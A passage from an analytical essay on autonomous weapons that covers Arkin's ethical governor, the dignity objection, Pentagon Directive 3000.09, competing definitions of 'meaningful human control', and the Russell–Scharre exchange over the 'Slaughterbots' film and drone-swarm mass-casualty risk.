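Proportionality is even harder to apply. The military value of a bridge changes once the enemy's tanks have crossed it, and so does the amount of civilian harm the law permits in attacking it. Lawyers apply the rule by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided in good faith. Sharkey feared that a rule this open to interpretation, combined with complicated surroundings, would lead machines to behave in unexpected and deadly ways.

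### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thought that engineers could build much of the law into the weapon. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check the weapon's intended actions and block the unlawful ones. Asaro described the idea, which works roughly as follows:

1. Programmers translate the law of war into constraints, meaning rules that prohibit certain actions in certain situations.
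2. For each mission, they add the rules of engagement (the army's own limits on when to use force) and the commander's orders.
3. In the field, the system compares what the weapon is about to do with the constraints that apply to the situation.
4. If it finds that the action is prohibited, the governor stops the weapon from carrying it out.

Arkin believed that such robots might obey the law better than soldiers do. A robot can risk its own destruction when nobody would expect a soldier to, so it does not have to shoot first. A soldier who meets an unidentified person may fire out of fear for his life, but in an example that Heyns reported, a robot could move closer and fire only if the person fired at it. Heyns conceded that robots would typically not act from revenge, panic or prejudice, and added, "Robots also do not rape." People who favour the weapons say that robots should be judged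 against how soldiers actually behave, which is often badly. Some have argued that if robots proved more law-abiding, armies might have a duty to use them.

The point about self-sacrifice fits the record of accidents. The Vincennes crew fired partly because they thought they were about to die, and an uncrewed ship could have waited. But armies would have to program expensive machines to hold fire even if that meant being destroyed, and a missile battery that waited could endanger the people on the base it protects. Asaro also noted that remotely piloted drones already keep soldiers out of danger without letting the machine decide whom to kill.

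A more serious difficulty is that the governor can be only as reliable as the weapon's perception of the situation. A rule against attacking people who have surrendered is easy to write, but it will not prevent an attack if the machine fails to recognise the surrender. A legal check would not have stopped the Patriot battery whose computer classified a British jet as an incoming missile, since the law allows a battery to shoot down missiles. A governor is more useful when the weapon or its commander has identified the target correctly but would attack it anyway.

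### Whether existing law is enough

In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, answered Human Rights Watch by arguing that autonomous weapons were not unlawful in themselves. Their argument depends on the difference between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use of a lawful one. A machine that can recognise a tank but not a civilian may be lawful to use in an empty desert. An officer who sent it into a town would break existing law, so a new treaty would add nothing. The officer can also judge proportionality before launch, as people do with other weapons.

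Heyns took a similar view on the narrow legal point. He thought it foreseeable that autonomous weapons could comply with the law in some circumstances and fail to in others. They might comply, for example, if they only returned fire on a traditional battlefield. This is more plausible than the claim that machines could never comply. But relying on existing law has a practical weakness, because states review their own new weapons and do not have to publish the results. Outsiders may learn that a weapon was unfit for towns only after someone has used it in one.

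### Whether a machine should decide at all

Heyns thought there might be something inherently wrong with letting a robot decide whom to kill, even if it made fewer legal errors than any soldier. If so, he thought, no level of competence could justify using it. The concern applies to killing enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

Asaro argued that killing a person is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and that it is arbitrary unless a human being considers whether to take that life. A machine can sort people into categories but cannot give a life this kind of consideration, so in his view a killing that a machine decides on is illegitimate, however accurate the sorting. Heyns similarly argued that machines "lack morality and mortality", and so should not have the power of life and death over people.

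Asaro supported this with a comparison to courts. He would not let a computer replace judges even if it reached correct verdicts more often, because a defendant has the right to question whether a rule fits the case and to put that question to someone who can understand it. Asaro believed that the law of war also presupposes human agents, because it requires them to deliberate, not merely calculate.

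The comparison is weaker than it looks, because enemy soldiers have no right to a hearing. The law lets an attacker kill them while they sleep, and a gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the people in it. It is hard to say how a missile, or a terrified nineteen-year-old with a rifle, shows the victim more respect than a robot does. Simpson and Müller made a related point about artillery, which nobody now considers disrespectful in itself. They expected people to get used to robots as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. They may be right, but people have also got used to things that were wrong, so this doesn't settle the moral question.

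Asaro replies that soldiers' failures should not set the standard. He also requires that the person in the loop have time to deliberate, training, information and accountability. Someone who presses a button to approve a list of targets "may be no better than an automaton". His position is consistent, but by its standard a good deal of ordinary warfare would be wrong.

A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend. The gunner's commander at least decided to shell that trench on that morning, but if a drone searches a district for several hours and attacks whoever matches its target profile, nobody has made a decision about the person it kills. This difference is large when the profile describes people and the search is long, and small when a weapon flies straight to a radar station that an officer chose. The narrower argument therefore supports tight limits on weapons that search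 for people more clearly than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser later argued that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. But a soldier who shoots a lawful target out of hatred also acts for the wrong reason, and we would usually blame his character without calling the shot unlawful.

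Those who want a human to decide must also say what they would do if this led to more deaths. Asaro answered that if software can tell civilians from fighters more accurately than soldiers can, soldiers should take its advice but still make the decision. This loses little of the software's benefit when there is a working radio link and time to think. When there is neither, someone who holds the dignity argument must either forgo the attack or accept that a worse decision-maker may kill more people. Heyns took on this hard case by asking his question on the assumption that the robots would save lives overall.

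Some objections concern what such weapons would do to the people who use them. Human Rights Watch thought they would remove non-legal safeguards, above all compassion, which sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians. Robots would not refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd, as human troops may. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) added that autonomous killing dehumanises the attackers as well as the targets, because official approval and routine wear down the attackers' moral restraint. Unlike Asaro's principle, these objections are partly predictions about behaviour, so evidence could support or weaken them.

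### What better machines would change

The Red Cross, whose own position came later, separated objections that depend on the limits of technology from those that do not. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) took up this distinction. The legal argument of 2012 depends most on those limits, so it weakens as machines get better at recognising people and interpreting what they do. Asaro wrote that no known computer system could weigh contradictory readings of a legal case and draw insight from them. Language models can now argue both sides of a case, although judging from a drone's camera whether someone is surrendering is a different task.

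His claim that the law itself requires a human decision does not weaken in this way, and neither does the dignity argument. But people who don't share the starting principle have little reason to accept the conclusion. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who opposed a ban, complained that the moral objection "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not".

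More reliable weapons would cause fewer deaths that nobody could explain. But if they become more reliable by learning and choosing more freely, Sparrow's responsibility gap would widen, and it would close only if the machines became persons.

### How the arguments became a demand for a ban

In September 2009, Asaro, Sparrow, Sharkey and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In its mission statement, the committee asked governments to begin discussing arms control for military robots, including a prohibition on armed autonomous systems, arguing that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". According to Duck of Minerva, an academic blog on world politics, the committee proposed a norm against the weapons at a meeting in Berlin in 2010, and in the spring of 2012 the British group Article 36 became the first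 nongovernmental organisation to suggest an outright ban. Human Rights Watch, which had far more influence, joined the call for a ban that November.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London on 23 April 2013. Its *Consensus* describes a coalition with a steering committee of nine nongovernmental organisations and representatives in 15 countries. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign, which wanted states to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. In a letter to the American ambassador at the Human Rights Council, Human Rights Watch (2013) asked for a treaty under which a human being must always make the decision to use lethal force against another. That wording reflects the dignity argument more than the legal one, since it makes no exception for machines that obey the law. It also would not prohibit a gun that shoots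 down missiles, because it covers only force against people.

Anderson and Waxman thought a ban would not work, because the technology was bound to come and would arrive in small steps. Asaro replied that inventing a weapon does not oblige armies to adopt it. He argued that the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs had made those weapons harder to sell at a profit and harder to use without consequences, even though they had not eliminated them. He also thought the small steps were a reason to draw a line early, before each step made the next look acceptable. He proposed that a human being must be "meaningfully involved" in every decision to use lethal force, wording close to the phrase "meaningful human control" that campaigners soon took up.

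Heyns asked for less than the campaign did. He wanted each state to adopt a moratorium while an expert panel worked out a policy. On 30 May 2013 he presented his report to the Human Rights Council and warned the delegates of "mechanical slaughter". Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) called this the first time states had discussed the subject in an international forum. That November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the 117 states then in the CCW agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014.

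## 2012 to 2019: Two standards for human involvement

When states agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, there were already two standards that fell between a total ban and unrestricted use. Since 2012, the Pentagon had required its weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The advocacy group Article 36 wanted international law to require "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. Some weapons would satisfy one standard and fail the other, even though the phrases sound alike.

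### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, requires engineers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of judgment. The rule covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones. It applies to design and doesn't specify how much judgment anyone must use in a particular attack. A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

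Much of the directive concerns testing. Engineers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour, and recheck the safety features after every change. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and switch its functions on and off. These rules address much of what went wrong with the Patriot batteries in 2003.

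Autonomous weapons generally also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The officials must verify that the weapon stays within the time the commander intended, and they examine the test plans and results, the protection against tampering and the legal review. The 2023 revision, which the White House told the Pentagon to update again in 2026, added a limit on area. It also required the officials to check that the weapon's targeting logic accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets.

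The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review in the 2023 text:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, again only against objects;
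- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

The 2023 version added the protection of uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 version required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not start choosing its own targets if the radio link failed. The 2023 exemption omits this requirement, but the condition that the weapon have no autonomous mode should have much the same effect.

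The directive does not prohibit any type of weapon. A gun that selects and shoots people by itself falls outside the defensive exemptions, so the three officials must review it, but they may approve it. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defence can waive their review. Under the 2012 text, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate part of the directive, which the clause doesn't mention, still requires the armed forces to review the legality of these weapons.

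Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the senior review is, because they have no decisions that show what the officials consider appropriate. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required the review. Perhaps the prospect of it discouraged the armed forces from proposing autonomous weapons, or everything they wanted fitted an exemption. When campaigners asked again in 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

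### The case for "appropriate" and the case against it

In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained why it preferred the word "judgment" to "control". It said an operator can have complete control over a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex. It also argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, and that the right level can differ between land and sea, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. The Phalanx gun is one example, since it has only seconds to react.

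Human Rights Watch replied that neither version of the directive explained what an appropriate level was or who would determine it. The first criticism is fair. As for the second, the directive does leave the decision to the three officials when a weapon needs their approval, but they decide in private and do not review exempt weapons.

The 2023 revision also removed several uses of the word "control". An official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch preferred "control" because it covers both the judgment and the act of carrying it out. This reasoning seems right, though incomplete. A commander may correctly judge that an attack should stop but have no radio link to stop it. The directive partly addresses this by requiring clear procedures for deactivation, but it doesn't require every weapon to be recallable in flight.

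Human Rights Watch's criticism of a new definition of "unintended engagement" is weaker. The definition expressly includes unacceptable collateral damage, but Human Rights Watch thought it covered only attacks on the wrong target and overlooked harm to bystanders.

### The origin of "meaningful human control"

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in a paper on British policy. A defence minister, Lord Astor, had just assured parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, his ministry had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the aircraft's system could properly assess the legal principles.

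Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets some of the parameters of a mission. If that were enough, a minister could truthfully describe any weapon as under human control. The group therefore asked for meaningful control and listed three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the objective, the weapon's effects and the reason for proposing each target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

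Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, expanded the list for the Geneva meeting of April 2016. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, started from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever, and a person who presses a button whenever a computer tells them to, without understanding why, does not really control anything. They proposed four elements:

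- technology that is predictable and reliable, and that its users can understand;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome they want, how the weapon works and the surroundings in which it will operate;
- human judgment and action while that information is still current, with some way to intervene in time;
- accountability, both for the commander and for the organisations that produce the weapon and the information.

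Control in this sense begins with the weapon's designers and continues after the attack, when investigators find out who was responsible. Roff and Moyes interpret the demand for timely intervention loosely, accepting that another system or process could intervene instead of a person and that "timely" might mean anything from picoseconds to days.

Roff and Moyes are much stricter about how much a single human decision can cover. The law of war requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that a human being must make a legal judgment about each attack. By their reasoning, a general who approves a campaign cannot make that judgment for every strike within it, and a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human decision.

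The law doesn't define how large an attack can be. One attack may involve several shots at several objects, and there is no agreed limit on how far apart the objects can be or how long the attack may last. In a companion paper, Article 36 (2016) feared that armies would use autonomous weapons to stretch the concept of an attack until a single approval covered a whole region. National legal reviews could not prevent this, because the reviewers would be applying rules about "attacks" while the use of these weapons changed what the word meant. The group also argued that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer duration always reduce control because the commander can predict less. A large stretch of open sea may still be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

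### A version modelled on existing weapons

In 2014 another campaign group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, went further and called for commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means to call off the attack rapidly. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) answered that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They argued that a standard hardly any attack in history would meet cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomous weapons.

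Horowitz and Scharre looked at how people control weapons that cause little controversy. A fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers, with only seconds to decide. The pilot still knows what the missile does and has reasons to believe that the target is hostile. They contrasted this with someone who sits in a room and fires a weapon each time a light comes on. From such cases they derived three requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. The military must also have designed and tested the weapon, and trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

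The standard does not require anyone to be able to recall the weapon after launch, which makes it achievable but less demanding in the area that most worried Article 36. Horowitz and Scharre left open whether people must control each attack or could exercise control at a higher level, for example by setting the rules of engagement. They also left open whether meaningful human control was a new legal duty or just a way of complying with existing ones.

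Their version is, unsurprisingly, close to the Pentagon's standard. Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Horowitz later worked at the Pentagon and, according to Breaking Defense, presented the 2023 revision to reporters. Governments and campaigners could therefore agree on the phrase "meaningful human control" while meaning quite different things by it.

### Control without steering

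In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to explain what control could mean when nobody is steering the machine. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces their theory to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for what they do if their actions come from a process that is their own and can respond to reasons. Someone acting under hypnosis arguably meets neither condition.

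Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a machine together with the people who design and use it. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. When a commander would have a good reason not to strike, the system should behave differently. The second, *tracing*, requires that the system's behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its use.

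The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado shows that a human operator does not guarantee tracking or tracing. The Army wanted to stop Iraqi missiles, but the software used much broader criteria, so it tracked that reason badly. Tracing was doubtful too, because the crew had not learned how the software produced false alarms, and the engineers who might have known were not there to decide whether to fire. Conversely, a weapon could satisfy both conditions with nobody watching it, if its planners understood it well and chose a place where no reason to hold fire was likely to arise.

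This partly answers Matthias and Sparrow, because armies can close the responsibility gap by refusing to use a weapon unless a suitable person can be held responsible for it. But a lawyer can't use the theory to determine how well a system must track reasons before it is fit to use, and people will disagree about which reasons are relevant. A weapon that carried out a commander's wish to terrorise a town would respond to his reasons, but not to the moral reasons he should have had.

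### One loitering munition under both standards

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a drone like the Harpy, to search a square ten kilometres on each side for two hours. Its target profile is the signal of one kind of air-defence radar. Intelligence officers believe several of these radars are in the area but don't know exactly where. The land is thinly populated, and the commander has a recent map of the buildings.

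Under the directive, this weapon is autonomous because the commander has chosen only a type of target, which doesn't count as a specific target group under the Pentagon's definition. No exemption applies, because the weapon is attacking rather than defending a base. The three officials can approve it if the tests show that it recognises the radar reliably, ignores decoys and stops after two hours.

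The munition could also be under meaningful human control. The commander knows how the seeker works, has evidence that the targets are there and can judge the danger to civilians across 100 square kilometres. The munition destroys itself on the first radar it hits, so it cannot attack again. A strict reader of Article 36 might still object that nobody made a legal judgment about that particular radar. The objection would be stronger if the commander launched twenty munitions, because the strikes could be 14 kilometres apart and hard to call one attack.

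The verdicts separate as the details change.

| Change to the example | Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| The square is 100 km on each side | Can pass, if the approval covers such a mission | Probably fails on land, may pass on open sea |
| The search lasts two days | Can pass, if the commander intends it | Fails unless someone can update or stop it |
| The profile describes armed people | Needs senior approval, but no rule prohibits it | Fails wherever armed civilians may be present |
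| An operator approves each radar within seconds, knowing nothing of its surroundings | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Fails |
| An operator selects one radar unit, and the munition searches only one square kilometre around it | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Passes |

A square 100 kilometres on each side covers 10,000 square kilometres, about the size of Lebanon. No commander could know where the civilians are throughout an area that large. The directive's limit on area depends on what the commander intends, so a commander who intends to search a whole country meets it. The officials would still have to consider the risk to non-targets, and might well refuse. But refusal would be at their discretion, whereas under Article 36's standard the commander's ignorance is itself a failure of control.

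Time also matters because, within two days, a mobile radar can drive into a village or two armies can agree on a ceasefire. If the commander renewed the order by radio every two hours, the munition would be back under meaningful control, but the radio link would make it easier to jam.

A target profile for armed people would be lawful only if nearly everyone carrying a weapon in the area were a fighter, because a camera can detect a rifle but not the legal status of the person holding it. The Pentagon's lawyers could reject such a weapon for that reason. Human Rights Watch does not want to leave that decision to them and wants a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people.

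The operator with a few seconds reverses the usual order, because here the weapon that escapes senior review is the one that fails Article 36's test. The directive's general duty to allow appropriate judgment still applies, as do its rules on training and controls. But the exemption depends on whether a person selects the target, and not on how well that person understands the selection. (Both of the semi-autonomous cases assume a munition with no autonomous mode.)

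### Whether the phrase is too vague

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, observed that meaningful human control was popular partly because nobody had settled what it meant. She worried that some interpretations could undermine existing protections for civilians, and wanted the law of war to set a minimum that any interpretation must meet. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper for the US Air Force's Air University, Cook supported meaningful human control but said that without further refinement it was "useless, and potentially harmful".

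It was also unclear what humans were supposed to control. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people might mean control over the weapon, its critical functions or individual attacks. The distinction matters for loitering munitions, because nobody controls their choice of target once they are in the air, but somebody may well control the attack as a whole.

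Article 36 answered that any adjective, including "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient", would need a definition, and that states should spend their time writing one. It preferred "meaningful" because the word expresses a general principle, while "appropriate" depends on context. This is a good reply to the United States, whose own term is no more precise, but it is less convincing to a lawyer who has to apply the rule. By 2016 Article 36 had a list of elements of meaningful human control, but no thresholds for how much information was enough or how long a search could last.

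The directive's wording is vague, but it requires three named officials to approve or refuse. A treaty with equally vague wording would leave each state to judge its own compliance. Amoroso and Tamburrini later tried to fix this in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* by letting the required control vary between weapons and uses, with strict control as the default and looser control only as an agreed exception. Their proposal accepts the American point about context but puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less human involvement. The negotiators in Geneva eventually combined the rival terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

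### Whether one person ever has control

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, argued in 2019 that participants in the debate misunderstood how militaries choose targets. Analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders may all work on a strike before a pilot takes off, and the pilot may drop a guided bomb on coordinates without seeing the target. An ordinary air strike like this lacks meaningful control if such control requires one person to know everything at the moment of attack.

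Horowitz and Scharre had already accepted much of this. They held that each person is responsible for their own part and may rely on others' decisions, but not blindly. Article 36 likewise expected information to come from many people and systems, but insisted that someone must eventually bring it together and make an informed judgment.

Ekelhof's description is accurate, and it rules out any version of the standard based only on the person who fires. But it gives only limited support to the case for autonomous weapons. In the planned air strike, someone in the organisation chose the building and considered who was near it. When the loitering munition finds a radar that nobody knew about, no one in the chain has chosen that target or considered who is near it, however many people took part. Dividing the work among many people also creates risks, as the captain of the Vincennes found when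 he relied on his crew's reports.

### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think "control" is the wrong word. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that control suits a person supervising a simple machine but contradicts the purpose of an autonomous one. Enemies jam the communication links that supervision needs, and waiting for a human loses the advantage of speed. They propose that commanders direct machines through mission command, the doctrine Western armies say they use with junior officers. A commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

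Their example is a driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, detects that its message has not got through, and takes the detour because delay could kill the soldier. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

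Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, which it is for an ambulance, but the same freedom is much more worrying in a weapon. If the loitering munition reached the edge of its square, lost its link and inferred that the commander would want it to attack the radar just outside, it would be attacking in a place that nobody had assessed. Although a commander can approve a detour afterwards, approving the attack afterwards would not undo any harm to people near the radar.

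The comparison with junior officers also fails on trust and punishment. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, so they refer instead to the commander's confidence in the machine. They would secure accountability through the military unit as a whole. But commanders can give officers so much freedom partly because an officer who exceeds an order can face a court martial. A machine cannot be threatened with punishment, so Sparrow's problem still applies.

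Their argument is strongest against the narrow definition of control they adopt, in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. Horowitz and Scharre never required either, and a commander who limits a munition to one kind of radar, one square area and two hours is already doing something close to command. "Command" is arguably a better name for setting such limits in advance, but the term does not help decide how wide the limits may be, because a commander's intent can cover the whole war.

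## 2015 to 2019: AI researchers warn of mass killing, arms races and accidental war

Sparrow, Asaro and Human Rights Watch feared that autonomous weapons would kill the wrong people or leave nobody accountable for the deaths. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, worried more about weapons that worked as intended. Human Rights Watch asked him in 2013 to support its new campaign. He later told the software company Zeta Alpha in an interview that he had disagreed with the group's arguments but backed a ban because the weapons would become weapons of mass destruction. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalled a milder reply, in which he suggested a code of conduct for computer scientists. In the same article, he said he began to worry about mass killing in 2015, while preparing a talk for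 the delegates in Geneva.

Russell did not expect moral arguments to sway governments that distrusted one another's morality, so he looked for one that appealed to their self-interest. Other researchers who worried about the long-term risks of AI joined him. Besides mass killing, they warned of an arms race and accidental war.

### Two letters, a film and a pledge

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from new technology, released its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. Many of the signatories shared the institute's concern. They included Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, co-founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, and its advisers Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). By Russell's count,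 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people eventually signed.

The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which is much narrower than a ban on military AI, or even on all autonomous weapons. The letter's definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones if people make all the targeting decisions. The word "offensive" excludes guns that defend ships against missiles. The phrase "beyond meaningful human control" allows any autonomous weapon that people control well enough, though in 2015 nobody had agreed how much control that was. The signatories' example of a weapon they wanted to ban was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them.

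The word "offensive" is also ambiguous. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) points out that some defensive systems already fire back automatically at the source of an attack.

In August 2017, 116 founders and heads of AI and robotics companies wrote to the states in the CCW. Their letter, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), warned of wars fought "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". It asked states to find a way to protect everyone from the dangers but did not use the word "ban". Fortune (2017) noted that the accompanying press release went further, saying the group wanted an international ban on the use of autonomous weapons.

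Russell thought the letters had not got the idea across. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said a senior Pentagon official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films. So Russell wrote a one-page outline for a film, which the Future of Life Institute funded.

In the film "Slaughterbots", which lasts under eight minutes, the head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises a face and kills its target. Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of Congress and university students. All the drones were computer-generated, but many of Russell's colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. The film premiered at the Geneva talks in November 2017, where the Russian ambassador angrily told Russell that such weapons could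 not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell guessed that a wartime crash programme would need less than two years.

In July 2018, researchers and companies signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), promising not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or support others in doing so. According to the Future of Life Institute (2018), more than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, had signed by the launch, along with 2,400 individuals. The pledge rests on a stricter principle than the 2015 letter: nobody should ever delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine, with no exception for defence. The pledge has no means of enforcement and does not bind arms companies that didn't sign.

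### Killing without operators

In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) argued that autonomous weapons would let a few people carry out mass killing. If a machine decides whom to kill, he told Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want". A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and it takes something like a whole country to feed, train and transport those soldiers. A million autonomous weapons need only a few people to buy and program them. He compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same job for each one.

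Put as a formula, the number of deaths is roughly

*money spent ÷ price of each weapon × share that get past the defences × share of those that kill someone.*

It has no term for operators. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gives $500 as the price of a small drone in Ukraine. At that price, half a billion dollars would buy a million weapons. Choussat also reports that three-quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets. If a quarter of the million got through and 80 per cent of those succeeded, a rate that Russell thought armies would find perfectly adequate, they would kill 200,000 people. With twice the money, the number of deaths would be 400,000.

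The same money could buy a million piloted drones, but a hundred pilots who each flew ten a day would need almost three years to use them all. The victims would have taken shelter or fought back long before then.

This calculation is crude. It leaves out the cost of developing the weapon, and deaths would stop rising in proportion to spending once many drones were chasing the same few people still outdoors. The result also depends heavily on the defences. If they stop 99 per cent of the drones instead of 75, the same attack kills 8,000 people, which is more than twice the toll of 11 September 2001 but no longer comparable to a nuclear weapon. Russell suggested that an attacker worried about failures could send three weapons for each target. If each works 80 per cent of the time and they fail independently, at least one succeeds in more than 99 per cent of cases. But failures caused by a defence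 are not independent, because a net that stops one drone will probably stop the next two.

Russell saw two further differences from nuclear weapons. A swarm could be selective, killing only the men of a city or the members of one ethnic group, and would leave the buildings standing. An attacker could also increase the killing gradually, from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand, without crossing an obvious line at which the rest of the world would feel obliged to act.

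### The exchange over "Slaughterbots"

Scharre called the film good propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He agreed that the technology existed. In the extracts reprinted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he objected to four assumptions about how people would use it:

- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
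- nobody will have an effective defence;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can organise large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre said that the United States was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He later said in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019) that people would have more incentive to invest in countermeasures if the threat grew. He also thought it was already too late to keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, so a treaty could not prevent that.

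Russell, Aguirre, Conn and colleagues (2018), in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, replied that the weapons could become available even if no government intended mass murder. The Switchblade, a small American drone for attacking soldiers, was already in mass production, and someone could easily turn it on civilians. It still needed a radio link and an operator. Russell and colleagues expected production to rise steeply and the price to fall below that of a Kalashnikov once it needed neither. They estimated the Islamic State's 2015 budget at about $2 billion, enough to buy millions of such weapons if a black market sold them.

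They answered the point about incentives with the example of the Blitz. Few people have had a better reason to develop air defences than the British in 1940, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties British countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective, worse than at the start. This is a fair warning against assuming that a defence will arrive on time. But British defences did catch up after three years, by which time tens of thousands of people had died. By the end of August 1944, with better radar and fuses, the British were bringing down most of the flying bombs that Germany sent towards London.

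The two sides disagreed less about terrorism than the titles of their articles suggest. Russell told Crowder that anyone with a few dozen drones may as well fly them by hand, and that autonomy only matters for attacks with tens of thousands. He therefore wanted a treaty to stop factories rather than hobbyists. In his final reply, Scharre predicted that armed groups would launch more and larger drone attacks, with more autonomy, but not on a scale that would make the drones weapons of mass destruction. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2018) that people could agree on what was technically feasible and still disagree about how institutions would respond.

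The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for both sides. Drones became cheap and numerous on a scale that few people expected in 2017, and Choussat attributes 80 per cent of the war's casualties to them. Jamming, the main defence, doesn't work against a drone that needs no signal, and Choussat judges that nets and energy weapons can protect particular places but not a whole city. This weakens Scharre's second point. His first has held up better, because armies have wanted drones that can tell an enemy vehicle from their own, and have mostly kept human pilots for that. Even Choussat, who thinks that weapons of the kind in the film are close, says that ethics and the lack of a military use hold them back more than engineering does. That is some reassurance about professional armies, but less about a government that wants a cheap way to threaten cities, which is the buyer Choussat has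 in mind.

### Why each side might remove the human

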